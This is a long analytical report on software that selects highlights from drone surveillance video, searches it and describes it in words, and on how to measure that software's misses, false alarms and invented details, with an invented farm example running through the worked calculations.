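AHA learned to rate relevance from 22,463 YouTube videos, each with at least 70,000 views. Its target for each frame was how often viewers had replayed that part of the video. Chang and colleagues gave each video a task by inserting its title into a template question, such as which segment addresses the topic. They acknowledge that replay counts favor clickbait and may not match expert judgment where safety is at stake. The two can differ widely because viewers replay goals and crashes, but few would replay a man walking slowly past the same gate for the third time.

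The labels for informativeness are even cruder. In each segment of the training videos, frames counted as informative if they fell between the halfway mark and a randomly chosen point no later than three quarters of the way through. All other frames counted as uninformative, whatever they showed. The idea was that early frames lack context and late ones repeat what the viewer already knows.

Even so, AHA does well on web video. On TVSum, a benchmark of 50 videos in categories such as parades and dog shows, its tuned version reached a mean average precision of 93.0 for the top five segments, against 87.1 for the best earlier method. When Chang and colleagues gave AHA the task from a video in a completely different category, it still scored 83.3, and with no task at all it scored 81.2. So most of the ranking came from a general measure of what looks striking. That works well for a dog show,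 but it may not for an hour of farmyard video, where little looks striking and the ranking has to rely mainly on the analyst's question.

The test closest to surveillance used video from a ground robot, not a drone. The robot explored the inside of a building on human instructions, and the video had long uneventful stretches and periods of static and darkness. AHA's scores peaked 18 times in eight minutes of this video. Chang and colleagues report that 16 peaks matched an instruction, such as one to take a better picture of some shoes, or another meaningful action. Of the other two, one coincided with an object of interest while the robot was still carrying out an earlier instruction, and the other may have been a false alarm.

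The result gives some indication of precision but none of recall. According to the main text, domain experts made the reference annotations by aligning the predicted peaks with instructions and visible changes in the video. But according to an appendix, the paper's authors identified the events by comparing the peaks with the times of the instructions and moments when the robot stood still. In both accounts, the search for events began from AHA's output, so an event without a peak could not count against it. If the robot had passed 40 things worth reporting and AHA's scores had peaked at 16 of them, the result would still have been 16 out of 18. In a fairer test, annotators would have listed the events from the transcript and the video before looking at the scores. The test would also have needed a comparison with randomly placed peaks, since some would fall near an instruction by chance.

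The test was not fully live either. Chang and colleagues say they smoothed the scores afterwards, before looking for peaks. In a separate speed test on a 17-minute video, AHA processed one frame a second on two powerful graphics processors. They warn that at this rate it would fall behind a live feed unless it skipped frames.

### Two ideas of importance

Novelty and relevance can diverge within a minute of video. Chang and colleagues asked AHA what objects were in a room and tracked both scores as the robot moved. When it entered a dark room, informativeness, the novelty score, rose because the scene had changed, but relevance stayed low because no objects were visible. When the robot approached a calendar it had already filmed from a distance, informativeness fell and relevance rose sharply.

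In the farm example, a request for vehicles at the gate would return the pickup's visit, however often the truck had come before, but not the two children in the yard. A novelty score might well select the children if nobody had been in the yard all day, but it could also select the goats. Novelty is therefore more useful for finding things an analyst has not thought to ask for. Analysts often watch a building for days to establish its routine, and relevance works better for that.

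The wider field of video summarisation defines importance slightly differently from either of these. Under the guidelines of *LVSum* (2026), a benchmark for long videos, the people who choose the reference segments should favour the "most exciting, impactful, or informative moments" and avoid repetition. Software that learns from such choices will tend to leave out the third identical visit to a house. AHA combines the two ideas by weighting them. Relevance counted almost eight times as much as informativeness in the robot test, but less than one and a half times as much in the untuned version.

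### Newer work on aerial video

Several recent prototypes select frames on the drone itself or adapt the selection to the kind of scene. Hirsch, Zasada-James and Baldwin designed a search-and-rescue drone with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, on board. It runs a lightweight object detector, picks out key frames and sends only the critical ones to the rescuers. This saves battery power and radio capacity, but while the drone is in the air, the rescuers can't check the frames it doesn't send. *AirVista-II* (2025) changes how it extracts key frames depending on the time scale of the scene.

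*Minimal Clips, Maximum Salience* (Pennec, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that divides a long video into short clips, uses a small model to describe each one, and passes the descriptions to a large language model, which selects the key moments. The method was not designed for drones, but it would suit an analyst's typed request. Its obvious weak point is that the descriptions can omit important details. If a clip shows men holding long objects and its description leaves the objects out, the language model cannot take them into account.

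Xu's prototype applies fixed rules instead of estimating importance. Before the flight, the operator fills in a "mission card" that names the events to report, the kinds of object involved and the area to watch. The drone detects and tracks objects and applies the rules to their tracks. Under the rule for people or vehicles coming together, for example, at least three tracked objects must reduce the distances between them by 30 per cent or more and finish within 120 pixels of one another. The drone then sends a record of the event, about 25 bytes on average, before any picture. An analyst can see exactly why the software reported something, which is hard to do with an autoencoder or with AHA. The drawback is that this method also relies on a fixed list, which covers behaviour as well as objects.

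Unlike AHA, Xu also tested the software against reference events derived from tracks that people had already annotated, so the test could reveal events the software missed. On drone videos that weren't used to develop it, the software found 58 per cent of 92 such gatherings. This measures only whether the software could apply its own rule to real footage, not whether an operator would have cared about those 92 events or whether the rule covers every gathering an operator would care about.

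A small computer of the kind a drone might carry could run the same software on live video only by skipping six of every seven frames. In a simulation of that rate on the videos used for development, recall fell from 69 to 28 per cent, because the tracker had too little information to link one position to the next.

Unlike the highlight methods, Xu's design lets the drone send a "withheld" record when the software can't determine whether an event took place, for instance because it has too little earlier video for comparison. The record includes a code for the reason. The analyst could then distinguish video in which nothing happened from video that the software couldn't assess. Xu has not yet tested whether these records work.

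## How does software search drone video and describe it in words?

To search drone video, software turns every clip and the analyst's request into lists of numbers, then returns the clips whose numbers best match those of the request. To write a summary, a vision-language model describes frames from each short stretch of video, and a language model merges the descriptions into one account. At least one company sells this kind of search software to governments. Most tests of summary-writing prototypes used web video instead of drone footage.

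### Searching by meaning

A neural network produces this list of numbers, which researchers call an *embedding*. Developers train the network on captioned pictures or video until each picture's numbers resemble those of its own caption more than those of other captions. An analyst can then search for "pickup at the gate" even if nobody has labelled a pickup or a gate in the recording. The search is not limited to a fixed list of things, as a detector with six classes is.

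The usual measure of resemblance treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. For a request q and a clip c:

similarity = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …) ÷ (√(q₁² + q₂² + …) × √(c₁² + c₂² + …))

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning. Suppose a simplified embedding has only two numbers, and the first rises with vehicles and the second with people. An analyst types "men unloading a truck", which becomes (4, 3). The archive holds three clips from the farm.

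| Clip | Numbers | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Two men unload the pickup | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| The tractor stands by the wall | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| Two children play in the yard | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The first clip scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, so the search correctly ranks it first.

Suppose the camera was pointing at the road when the pickup came, so the archive holds only the other two clips. For the same request, the software now ranks the tractor clip first, at 0.80. It ranks whatever clips it has, so one always comes first, even if none is relevant.

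One remedy is to hide clips whose similarity to the request falls below a cut-off, say 0.85, but this can also hide real events. Suppose the drone did film the unloading, but dust hid most of the truck and the clip's numbers came out as (1, 7). Its similarity to the request is 0.71, lower than the tractor's, so any cut-off strict enough to remove the tractor also removes the real event, and the analyst sees no results.

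An empty or poor result therefore doesn't show that nothing happened. The event may also have been too small or too far from the middle of the picture. The search method in *AirVT-15k* takes 16 frames from each clip, shrinks them until the shorter side is 224 pixels, and keeps only the central square. This discards about 44 per cent of a widescreen frame before the search begins. A truck 50 pixels long in a 4K frame shrinks to about five pixels.

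In tests on AirVT-15k, the software ranked the right clip first for 32 per cent of requests and in the top ten for 74 per cent. On CapERA, an older collection of aerial videos, it ranked the right clip in the top ten for only 41 per cent. The wording of the requests may explain part of the gap, since ChatGPT-6 drafted those for AirVT-15k, while those for CapERA were based on captions written by people. Every request in both tests had a matching clip, so the tests don't show what the software does when no clip matches. *TCMA* (2025), which describes another prototype for searching drone video, notes that models trained to match ordinary pictures with text don't fully transfer to this task.

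### From VIRAT to a searchable index

In 2008 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to make drone video searchable with a programme called VIRAT, the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool. DARPA wanted analysts to be able to find all footage in which three or more people stood together, and to receive live alerts when, for example, someone entered a building. The programme's plan listed dozens of activities to look for, including digging, loitering and loading a vehicle. A later DARPA programme, Mind's Eye, aimed to develop software that could recognise actions, or "verbs", as well as people and objects, and so describe events more fully.

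Some early searches used drawings instead of words. *Retrieval in Long Surveillance Videos using User Described Motion & Object Attributes* (Castañón, Elgharib and colleagues, 2014) describes a system in which the analyst draws a route on the picture and the software looks for objects that moved along it. The software stores simple facts about each small tile of the picture, such as movement, size and colour, then pieces together tiles that match the route in the right order. In aerial footage, moving waves and the edges of trees produced many false detections, so the software discarded any moving patch larger than 150 pixels. This cut false alarms by 72 per cent for cars and 96.5 per cent for people. An analyst could search for a kind of movement that nobody had listed in advance, but couldn't ask what the moving person was carrying.

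*Captioning of full motion video from unmanned aerial platforms* (Bosch, Gifford and colleagues, 2019) presents a prototype that wrote summaries of short clips, described individual objects and what they were doing, and labelled every pixel with a category. The team tested it on two public datasets, one of them from VIRAT.

Airis Labs, an Israeli company founded in 2023, now sells governments a searchable index of video. The video includes footage from drones, security cameras and smartphone uploads, according to The Next Web's *Airis Labs comes out of stealth with $60M*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап превращает хаос огромного объема видео в ценные разведданные* explains how the index works. The software turns every few frames into an embedding and cuts the video into short pieces, each with a time code. An analyst can type "find the blue pickup" or upload a photo of a person and get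 times and links for the matching moments. Because the index is much smaller than the video, the software can search it in a fraction of a second without processing the footage again.

In an announcement reported in Globes' *Israeli AI defense-tech co Airis Labs raises $60m*, the company describes its product as "helping ensure critical signals are never missed", but any similarity search can miss relevant footage. The company also says the product is validated by the analysts who rely on it, "not by benchmarks". Those analysts see only the clips that the search returns, so their approval is weak evidence about what it misses.

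### From frames to words

A vision-language model can't take in all the frames of a long recording. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains more than 18,000 frames, according to *Semantic Event Graphs for Long-Form Video Question Answering* (2026), so the hour at the farm has about 108,000. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues tested 11 models in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (2026), and the maximum number of frames each model could accept ranged from 8 to 256. Spread over an hour, 256 frames is one every 14 seconds, and two men can carry something indoors in less time than that. Eight frames is one every seven and a half minutes, so the children's six minutes in the yard could fall entirely between two of them.

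Next, an encoder turns each chosen frame into tokens. In the usual design, which *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (Zhan and Yuan, 2026) describes, a connecting layer then converts the tokens into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. The paper notes that objects in drone pictures are sometimes only 10 pixels across. One common encoder takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. If software shrinks a 4K frame to fit, a 10-pixel object ends up less than two pixels across. The model may still describe the yard, the road and the pickup correctly.

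Keeping more detail takes more tokens, so designers have to ration them. *SkyVLaM* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for drone video that condenses the whole video into 33 tokens and keeps full detail only for the six consecutive frames that the condensed version represents worst. The total is 3,489 tokens, nearly all of them used for those six frames. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of tokens, but a brief event anywhere else in the video can be captured only in the 33 condensed tokens.

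The model can also write things that the frames don't support. Because it has learned which words tend to go together, it may add something to a familiar scene that isn't there. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses EventHallusion, a test with 397 videos that includes rare events that break such expectations and questions that suggest events the video doesn't contain. In surveillance video, a walled compound, a pickup and a long object may make "armed" a likely next word, even if nobody could identify the object from the pixels. An analyst who asks "What weapon is he carrying?" has already suggested to the model that there is a weapon.

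Models also make mistakes about who did what, and when. Chew and colleagues inserted advertisements into unrelated videos, or joined clips of different activities, and asked whether a person in one part had done something shown only in another. For example, they put a McDonald's advertisement in a film about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and asked whether Tyson was having McDonald's. Across four versions of the test, the 11 models wrongly answered yes 24 to 30 per cent of the time on average. They did so only 9 to 12 per cent of the time when asked about something that appeared nowhere in the video, so a general tendency to say yes explains less than half of the errors. Chew and colleagues use the term "bag of events" for this failure, in which the model detects the events but not which ones belong together.

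Models made these errors more often when the two parts were close together, and giving them more frames didn't reduce the errors. People made the mistake on 0 to 3 per cent of a sample of the questions, and an agent built on GPT-5.5 made it on 4 to 6 per cent. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the model. None of this was drone video. The task might be harder there, because the people are small and look alike and everything happens in the same place. In the farm example, a model could recognise both the long objects and the motorcycle but wrongly report that the motorcyclist was carrying the objects. *ELV-Halluc*, a benchmark presented in 2026, focuses on this kind of error, in which a model reads the separate frames correctly but combines them into the wrong event.

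### Merging the descriptions

For long recordings, developers often have a model describe short segments one at a time and then condense the text in steps. In *Hierarchical Long Video Understanding with Audiovisual Entity Cohesion and Agentic Search* (2026), a language model groups neighbouring descriptions into scenes, summarises each scene, and then summarises the whole video from the scene summaries. This approach allows much denser sampling than 256 frames an hour. But any detail missing from the first descriptions is lost, as it is when highlights are chosen from text descriptions.

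Cutting video at fixed intervals can also separate facts that belong together. In the farm video, a cut just after the pickup stops could leave one description of a parked vehicle and another of two men walking, with nothing to connect them. *EMMA* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the boundaries of events instead of cutting at fixed intervals.

An invented example shows how wording can change along the way. On another afternoon at the farm, the software describes one 30-second clip as "A person carrying a long object, possibly a tool, walks along the wall." In the neighbouring clips, it describes two people beside a pickup and someone standing at the gate.

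A language model first condenses these descriptions into a scene summary: "A man with a possible weapon patrols the wall while another watches the gate." It then merges that summary with those from the rest of the afternoon: "An armed man patrols the compound."

The first round changed "possibly a tool" to "possible weapon", which kept the doubt but replaced a harmless possibility with a dangerous one. It also changed "walks" to "patrols", which implies a purpose, and "person" to "man". The second round dropped the word "possible", as people often do when they shorten a text, so an officer who reads the last version has no sign that there was ever any doubt. A more faithful summary would have been hardly any longer: "One person carried a long object that the software could not identify."

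Developers know that the early descriptions can be unreliable. In *MR. Video* (2025), the instructions for the merging step state that the analyses of separate segments may contain guesses and may contradict one another. The model is told to merge them carefully and pass on what is reliable. In surveillance, that instruction could make matters worse, because a model that has to produce one reliable account may resolve a contradiction it should report. If one clip appears to show a tool and the next a rifle, the reader needs to know about the disagreement.

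### How much do models invent and leave out?

The closest measurements to drone surveillance concern still pictures. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, used a collection of machine-written captions for aerial images in which people had marked every word the image did not support. Of the 1,232 captions in the test set, 627, or about half, contained at least one such word. That proportion comes from one collection and is a poor guide to how the newest models would perform. The invented items included trucks, cars, people and handbags, which are ordinary enough that they may not make a reader suspicious.

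Basak and colleagues trained a smaller model to check captions against the pictures and mark invented words. They report a recall of 77 per cent, but they also credit the checker for correctly leaving clean captions (those with no invented words) unmarked. A checker that never marks anything scores 38 per cent this way. Going by their figures without the clean captions, the trained checker found about two thirds of the invented words. It also wrongly marked something in 9 per cent of the clean captions.

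Another model then rewrote the captions. When it had only the text, it tended to delete the marked word or use a vaguer one, so that a wrong "truck" became "vehicle". When it also had the picture, it could write the correct "white car". For an analyst, even "vehicle" is a great improvement, because it is true. Human judges compared 100 captions before and after rewriting and found fewer inventions in 80 and more in one. Basak and colleagues describe the 100 as a random sample, but the 80 improvements are puzzling because about half the captions in the test set had no marked inventions to remove. Either the sample was unusual or the original annotators had overlooked some errors.

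*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) compares models' descriptions of videos with people's and scores invention and omission separately. Invention includes false statements about the order of events. The paper reports that models invent far more when they write freely than when they choose among given answers, so a model's good score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how much it will invent in a written summary. Most of the models tested omitted more than they invented.

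Saving computing power can make the omissions worse. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) applies the same two scores, on which lower is better, to a model that keeps only a tenth of its visual tokens. The omission score rose from 73 to between 76 and 81, depending on the method, while the invention score stayed close to its original 55, so a developer who checked only for false statements would have seen almost no change.

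A model's general ability does not reliably predict whether it will invent details. In a comparison in *Beneath the Scores* (2026), a system called EVA had the best results on two tests of finding and understanding things in long videos, but did poorly on two tests for invented details. A buyer would need to test directly for both invented and omitted details, using footage like their own.

### Linking sentences to clips

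If every sentence in a summary linked to its source clip, an officer who read "armed man" could check the footage. It might not show what the man was carrying, but the officer would see only a few dark pixels beside a small figure and realize that there was little evidence he was armed.

Several prototypes provide some form of such links. Zhao and colleagues store the raw video, descriptions of clips and descriptions of events in three connected layers, so their software can start from a broad event and narrow the evidence to particular clips. *Semantic Event Graphs* converts video into a timeline of interactions between people and objects, and a language model answers questions from the relevant part of it. In a test on only five YouTube videos, this cut the text the model processed by 91 per cent, and its answers were right 65 per cent of the time, as often as with the full timeline.

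Software by Jing and colleagues links phrases to parts of the picture. When it writes "several pedestrians" about a drone video, it also outlines the pedestrians in the frames. On 20 test videos, its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 37 per cent, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. That may be enough to show an analyst where to look, but it is a poor basis for counting people.

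A link shows which clip a sentence came from, but not whether the clip supports it, so some software also checks the wording. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) presents 1,167 videos with captions in which the unsupported words are marked, and uses them to train a model to find such words. Combined with links, a checker like this could highlight a word such as "armed" and open the clip beside it.

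Links and checkers both start from what the summary contains, so neither helps with omissions. The summary doesn't mention the two children at the farm, so no link leads to them. To help a reader find them, the software could show a timeline of the whole recording that marks which stretches contributed to the summary, which the software described but left out, and which it never sampled. An analyst with a few minutes to spare could then play some of the unused footage.

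## Which error rates matter when a person sees only the summary?

The most important error rate is the share of relevant events that the summary omits, measured separately for each kind of event that could change a decision. The number of false alarms per hour comes next, because it determines how much of the viewer's time the software wastes. A single accuracy percentage doesn't show either rate. The test results in this section come from ground cameras, web video and films, so they are a better guide to measuring errors than to how often drone software makes them.

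### One recording, several figures

Suppose a drone records 20 hours of video, which software divides into 7,200 ten-second clips. Six of the clips are relevant. The software finds 90 per cent of relevant clips and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 5.4 of the six relevant clips and 144 of the other 7,194, or about 149 in all. An analyst can watch those in 25 minutes.

This software classifies 98 per cent of the clips correctly. Software that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would classify 7,194 of them correctly, or 99.9 per cent. When relevant clips are this rare, accuracy mostly measures how often the software leaves irrelevant clips unflagged.

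Precision is only about 4 per cent, because about five of the 149 flagged clips are relevant. The reason is the low *base rate*, which is how often the thing sought occurs in the footage at all. If r is recall, f is the share of irrelevant clips that the software wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, then:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is six in 7,200, or 0.08 per cent. If the drone had filmed a busy depot with 600 relevant clips, the same software would have found 540 of them and flagged 132 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 80 per cent. Precision measured on a test set full of events is therefore a poor guide to precision on a quiet road. To reach even 50 per cent precision on the quiet recording, the software could flag only about one in 1,300 irrelevant clips, instead of one in 50.

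People often overlook this. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which concerns software that looks for rare defects in pictures of structures, explains that people expect a positive result from a seemingly accurate system to be probably right. Published figures can encourage this mistake. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial typically report a measure called AUC, but rarely report precision at the setting in use. AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen relevant item above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The software in the example would have a high AUC, roughly 0.94, even though 96 per cent of its alerts would be wrong.

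Requiring several suspicious signs at once doesn't necessarily help. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each fact. The system would still flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system found them all, its precision would again be about 4 per cent.

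### The chance of missing something

The software misses an average of 0.6 relevant clips per recording, but an analyst wants to know whether the summary of a particular recording leaves anything out. If the errors are independent, the software has a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of finding all six relevant clips and a 47 per cent chance of missing at least one. With a recall of 70 per cent, the figure Ukraine's defence ministry gives for its detector, the chance of missing at least one would be 88 per cent.

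In practice, errors tend to occur together. If all six clips show the same man under the same trees, whatever hides him in one will probably hide him in the others. In the extreme case, the software finds either all six clips or none. The chance of at least one miss then falls to 10 per cent, but the chance of missing all six rises from one in a million to the same 10 per cent. That is much worse if the six clips show a single event, because any one of them might have alerted the analyst.

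An average can also hide conditions in which the software works badly. Suppose five in six recordings are made in daylight, with 98 per cent recall, and the rest in infrared, with 50 per cent recall. If every recording has six relevant clips, overall recall is 90 per cent. The chance of missing at least one clip is 11 per cent for a daylight recording and 98 per cent for an infrared one, so an analyst with an infrared recording needs the recall figure for infrared.

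### When the reel is too short

Even perfect software can't show everything that matters if the review budget is too small. Suppose that 12 of the 180 clips in half an hour of video matter, and the reel holds nine. That is a budget of 5 per cent, as in the Baltimore trial. However good the ranking, the reel leaves out at least three of the 12, so recall can't exceed 75 per cent. Whenever there are more relevant clips than places in the reel:

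highest possible recall = places in the reel ÷ relevant clips in the footage

A viewer would find it difficult to notice that three relevant clips are missing. If all nine clips in the reel are relevant, its precision is 100 per cent, and the software seems to be working perfectly. A longer reel would include the missing clips, but a better model wouldn't recover them. The software could also report how many omitted clips scored nearly as high as those it kept.

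The six relevant clips in the 20-hour recording would take little time to watch, but they are mixed with false alarms that also take up the analyst's time. An analyst with ten minutes can watch 60 of the 149 flagged clips. If the software doesn't rank them, those 60 will include about two of the six relevant clips on average, and effective recall falls from 90 to 36 per cent. The software's recall matches the share of relevant clips the analyst sees only if the analyst watches everything the software flags.

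### Errors the viewer can't see

An analyst who watches all 149 clips will recognise the false alarms but won't learn how many relevant clips are missing, and this can distort how people adjust the software. Suppose the analyst complains about the false alarms, and the developer chooses a stricter setting that flags 0.2 per cent of irrelevant clips but finds only 60 per cent of relevant ones. The analyst now gets 18 clips instead of 149, and one in five is relevant instead of one in 28. The analyst can't see that the average number of misses has risen from 0.6 to 2.4.

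Developers face pressure to limit false alarms. *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which police and security staff had little tolerance for them. For this reason, one of the two settings in the paper's own tests favours precision over recall.

Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag a clip if its chance of being relevant is above 1 ÷ (k + 1). For an analyst reviewing an archive, a false alarm wastes ten seconds. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted viewings, the analyst should see every clip with a chance above one in 1,001. The average clip in the 20-hour recording has a chance of one in 1,200, so the software should flag any clip that is more than about 20% likelier than average to be relevant. A false alarm is much more serious if someone acts on an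 alert without opening the clip, because a false report of a weapon could then get a person killed.

Misses also endanger different people. Missing a rifle at a farm endangers troops who are about to enter it, while missing a child there endangers the child if a commander is considering a strike. Both misses count equally in a recall figure. Suppose a test set has 90 clips of weapons and ten of children, and the software finds 89 of the weapon clips and one of the clips with children. Its recall is 90 per cent, even though it missed nine of the ten clips with children.

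### Frames, events and hours

The same false alarms can also look rare or frequent depending on the unit. In the 20-hour example, the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of irrelevant clips. That is about seven false alarms an hour, or about 720 wrongly flagged frames an hour at ten frames a second.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour for a detector set to catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames. Each false alarm is a single normal frame. The video has ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detector flagged almost nine in ten normal frames. An operator wouldn't receive a separate alert for each one. The detector was deliberately simple: it learned what was normal in one scene and flagged whatever looked different. Most of the tests used a different scene from the one it had learned, and in those its average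 AUC was 0.499, no better than guessing. On familiar scenes its average AUC was 0.704, but it still produced about 26,000 false alarms an hour.

Counting frames also gives long events more weight than short ones. Suppose one man loiters at a gate for ten minutes and another hands over a bag in ten seconds. Software that catches the loitering and misses the handover has found 98 per cent of the relevant frames but only half of the events.

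Rashvand and colleagues measured how much results depend on whether single frames or whole alerts are scored. They tested three models that look for unusual behaviour in people's poses. On one difficult dataset, the models had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64 for single frames. The team then joined flagged frames into alerts and counted an alert as correct if the time it shared with a real event was at least a fifth of the total time the two covered. By that standard, fewer than one alert in ten was correct. One model found 85 of the 137 events, but its precision implies that it raised about 850 alerts.

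Rashvand and colleagues conclude that scores for single frames make models look better than they are. But an AUC of 0.62 is already weak, so the poor result for events is not very surprising. On an easier dataset, a model with an AUC of 0.87 found 91 per cent of events, and 65 per cent of its alerts were correct. Counting events still makes sense because people respond to events. For live alerts, delay also matters, and *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that neither AUC nor average precision accounts for it.

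### Plotting misses against false alarms

A US government test series called ActEV, short for Activities in Extended Video, reports something closer to what a viewer needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it. Software has to find every instance of 20 activities, such as opening a car door or picking up an object. NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* defines two measures:

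miss rate = real instances the software missed ÷ all real instances

false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ minutes of video

NIST plots the miss rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, so a buyer who knows how many false alarms staff can handle can read off the share of events the system would miss. The main score is the miss rate at 0.1 false alarms a minute, or six an hour, for each activity. An operator who wanted alerts for all 20 activities at that rate could therefore get 120 false alarms an hour.

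*An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) gives results from a test on 16 hours of video. The best team's software missed 63 per cent of instances, or 58 per cent when it had to identify only what happened and when, not where in the picture. The 20-hour example is generous by comparison, because it assumes software that misses only 10 per cent of relevant clips while raising 0.12 false alarms a minute, close to the ActEV limit. However, the test results are four years old and come from ground cameras filming actors at a training centre. The public dataset that goes with the test has 328 hours of ground-camera video and only 4.2 hours of drone video.

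ActEV also shows how a badly chosen measure can make software worse for its users. *MEVA* (2020) describes an earlier leaderboard that counted an activity as found if the software detected it for at least one second, and counted false alarms by their total duration. A hundred one-second false alarms therefore counted no more than one that lasted 100 seconds. According to the TRECVID overview, developers who optimised for duration produced software that split its detections into many tiny pieces. When evaluators tried to review the output of the best systems, the number of detections overwhelmed them. After NIST began counting false alarms individually, the software produced fewer and better detections.

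ActEV averages its results over all 20 activities, so missing a person who sits down counts as much as missing one who hands an object to someone else.

### Benchmarks that reward taste

Researchers who develop highlight reels mostly use two other benchmarks, SumMe and TVSum (the web videos on which Chang and colleagues tested AHA). According to *Semantic-Guided Unsupervised Video Summarization* (2026), SumMe has 25 videos of one to six minutes, and those in TVSum last one to 11 minutes. For SumMe, 15 to 18 people made their own summary of each video. For TVSum, 20 people rated the importance of each part from 1 to 5. The traditional score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the frames that the software and a person both chose:

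F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries*, tested this score by giving every frame a random importance and leaving the rest of the process unchanged, including the usual way of cutting the video into segments. On TVSum, the random summaries scored 0.57. Published methods scored between 0.36 and 0.64, and people scored 0.54 when the team compared each person's choices with those of the others. On SumMe, random summaries scored 0.41 when the team compared each with the person it matched best, while published methods scored 0.40 to 0.45 and people scored 0.54.

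Random choices do so well because the software averages scores within segments, so a long segment takes up more of the summary without scoring higher. The software therefore picks almost only short segments, and the reference summaries in TVSum go through the same selection. Suppose a video has equal numbers of one-second and three-second segments. The short ones make up a quarter of its length. A summary made only of short segments must include 60 per cent of them to cover 15 per cent of the video, so two random summaries will share about 60 per cent of their frames. Otani and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.58 for random summaries with segments of about these lengths.

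The survey by Apostolidis and colleagues also lists several published methods that did no better than chance. One of them, the autoencoder method that the SEI tried on the Baltimore footage, scored 37.7 per cent on SumMe and 51.5 per cent on TVSum, against 40.2 and 54.4 per cent for random summaries. This is weak evidence that the method is bad for surveillance, because good choices score barely higher than random ones on the benchmark.

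Some researchers have stopped using F1. *Video Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) leaves it out because F1 favours short shots over important ones. The usual replacement, proposed by Otani and colleagues, compares how the software and people rank the frames. One such measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of frames that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random rankings average 0. Tariq, Raza and Son (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Decoder-Aligned Learning for Video Summarization*, report 0.179 to 0.229 for their model on TVSum, depending on how they divided the videos for training and testing. The figure for people is 0.177, so the model matches the level of agreement between people. Leaving ties aside, though, two viewers agree on which of two frames is more important only about 59 per cent of the time.

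Rank correlation improves on F1 because random scores no longer do well, but both measures reward agreement with viewers' taste. If a reel shares eight of its nine clips with the reference, its F1 is 0.89 whether the missing clip shows a goat or a child. The benchmarks also contain the wrong kind of video for this purpose. *Demystifying Multi-Faceted Video Summarization* (Kaushal, Sahoo and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of choosing frames and found that surveillance video needs a method that picks out unusual moments, while films need one that picks representative scenes.

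The same TRECVID evaluation included a better way to test summaries, although it used feature films. Assessors watched each film and listed the key facts about a character. Other assessors then checked how many of those facts appeared in a machine-made reel or text. A summary with five of 13 facts scored 0.385. The list of facts doesn't depend on what the software chose. In a test on the invented farm video, an assessor who watched the whole hour would have listed the children, and a summary without them would have lost marks.

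### Estimating what the software missed

A test set with known events gives an estimate of recall, but a unit also needs to know how the software performs on its own footage. It can check this by having an analyst watch a random sample of the clips the software discarded. In the 20-hour recording, the software discarded 7,051 clips. Watching 300 of them takes an analyst 50 minutes, twice as long as watching the flagged clips took.

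Finding no relevant clips among the 300 proves very little. When a random sample of n clips contains no misses, the true share of misses could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95 per cent confidence. Here that is 1 per cent, or about 70 missed clips. If the software had missed 70, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. With five relevant clips found and 70 missed, recall would be 7 per cent. The check therefore can't distinguish software that finds 90 per cent of relevant clips from software that finds hardly any.

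Enlarging the sample only slowly improves the chance of finding a rare miss. If the software missed exactly one clip, a sample of 300 clips has a 4 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the analyst would have to watch 95 per cent of the discarded video, which takes more than 18 hours. The analyst therefore can't use random checks to show that the software missed no rare events in a particular recording.

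Spot checks of discarded clips are more useful when a unit combines them across recordings. If analysts check 300 discarded clips from each of 100 similar recordings, they watch 83 hours of video. If the software misses an average of 0.6 events per recording, they should find two or three of the missed events. That gives a rough estimate of how the software performs in general and shows what some of the missed events look like. Analysts could find more misses by watching the discarded clips that came closest to the threshold, but they would overlook cases where the software was confidently wrong.

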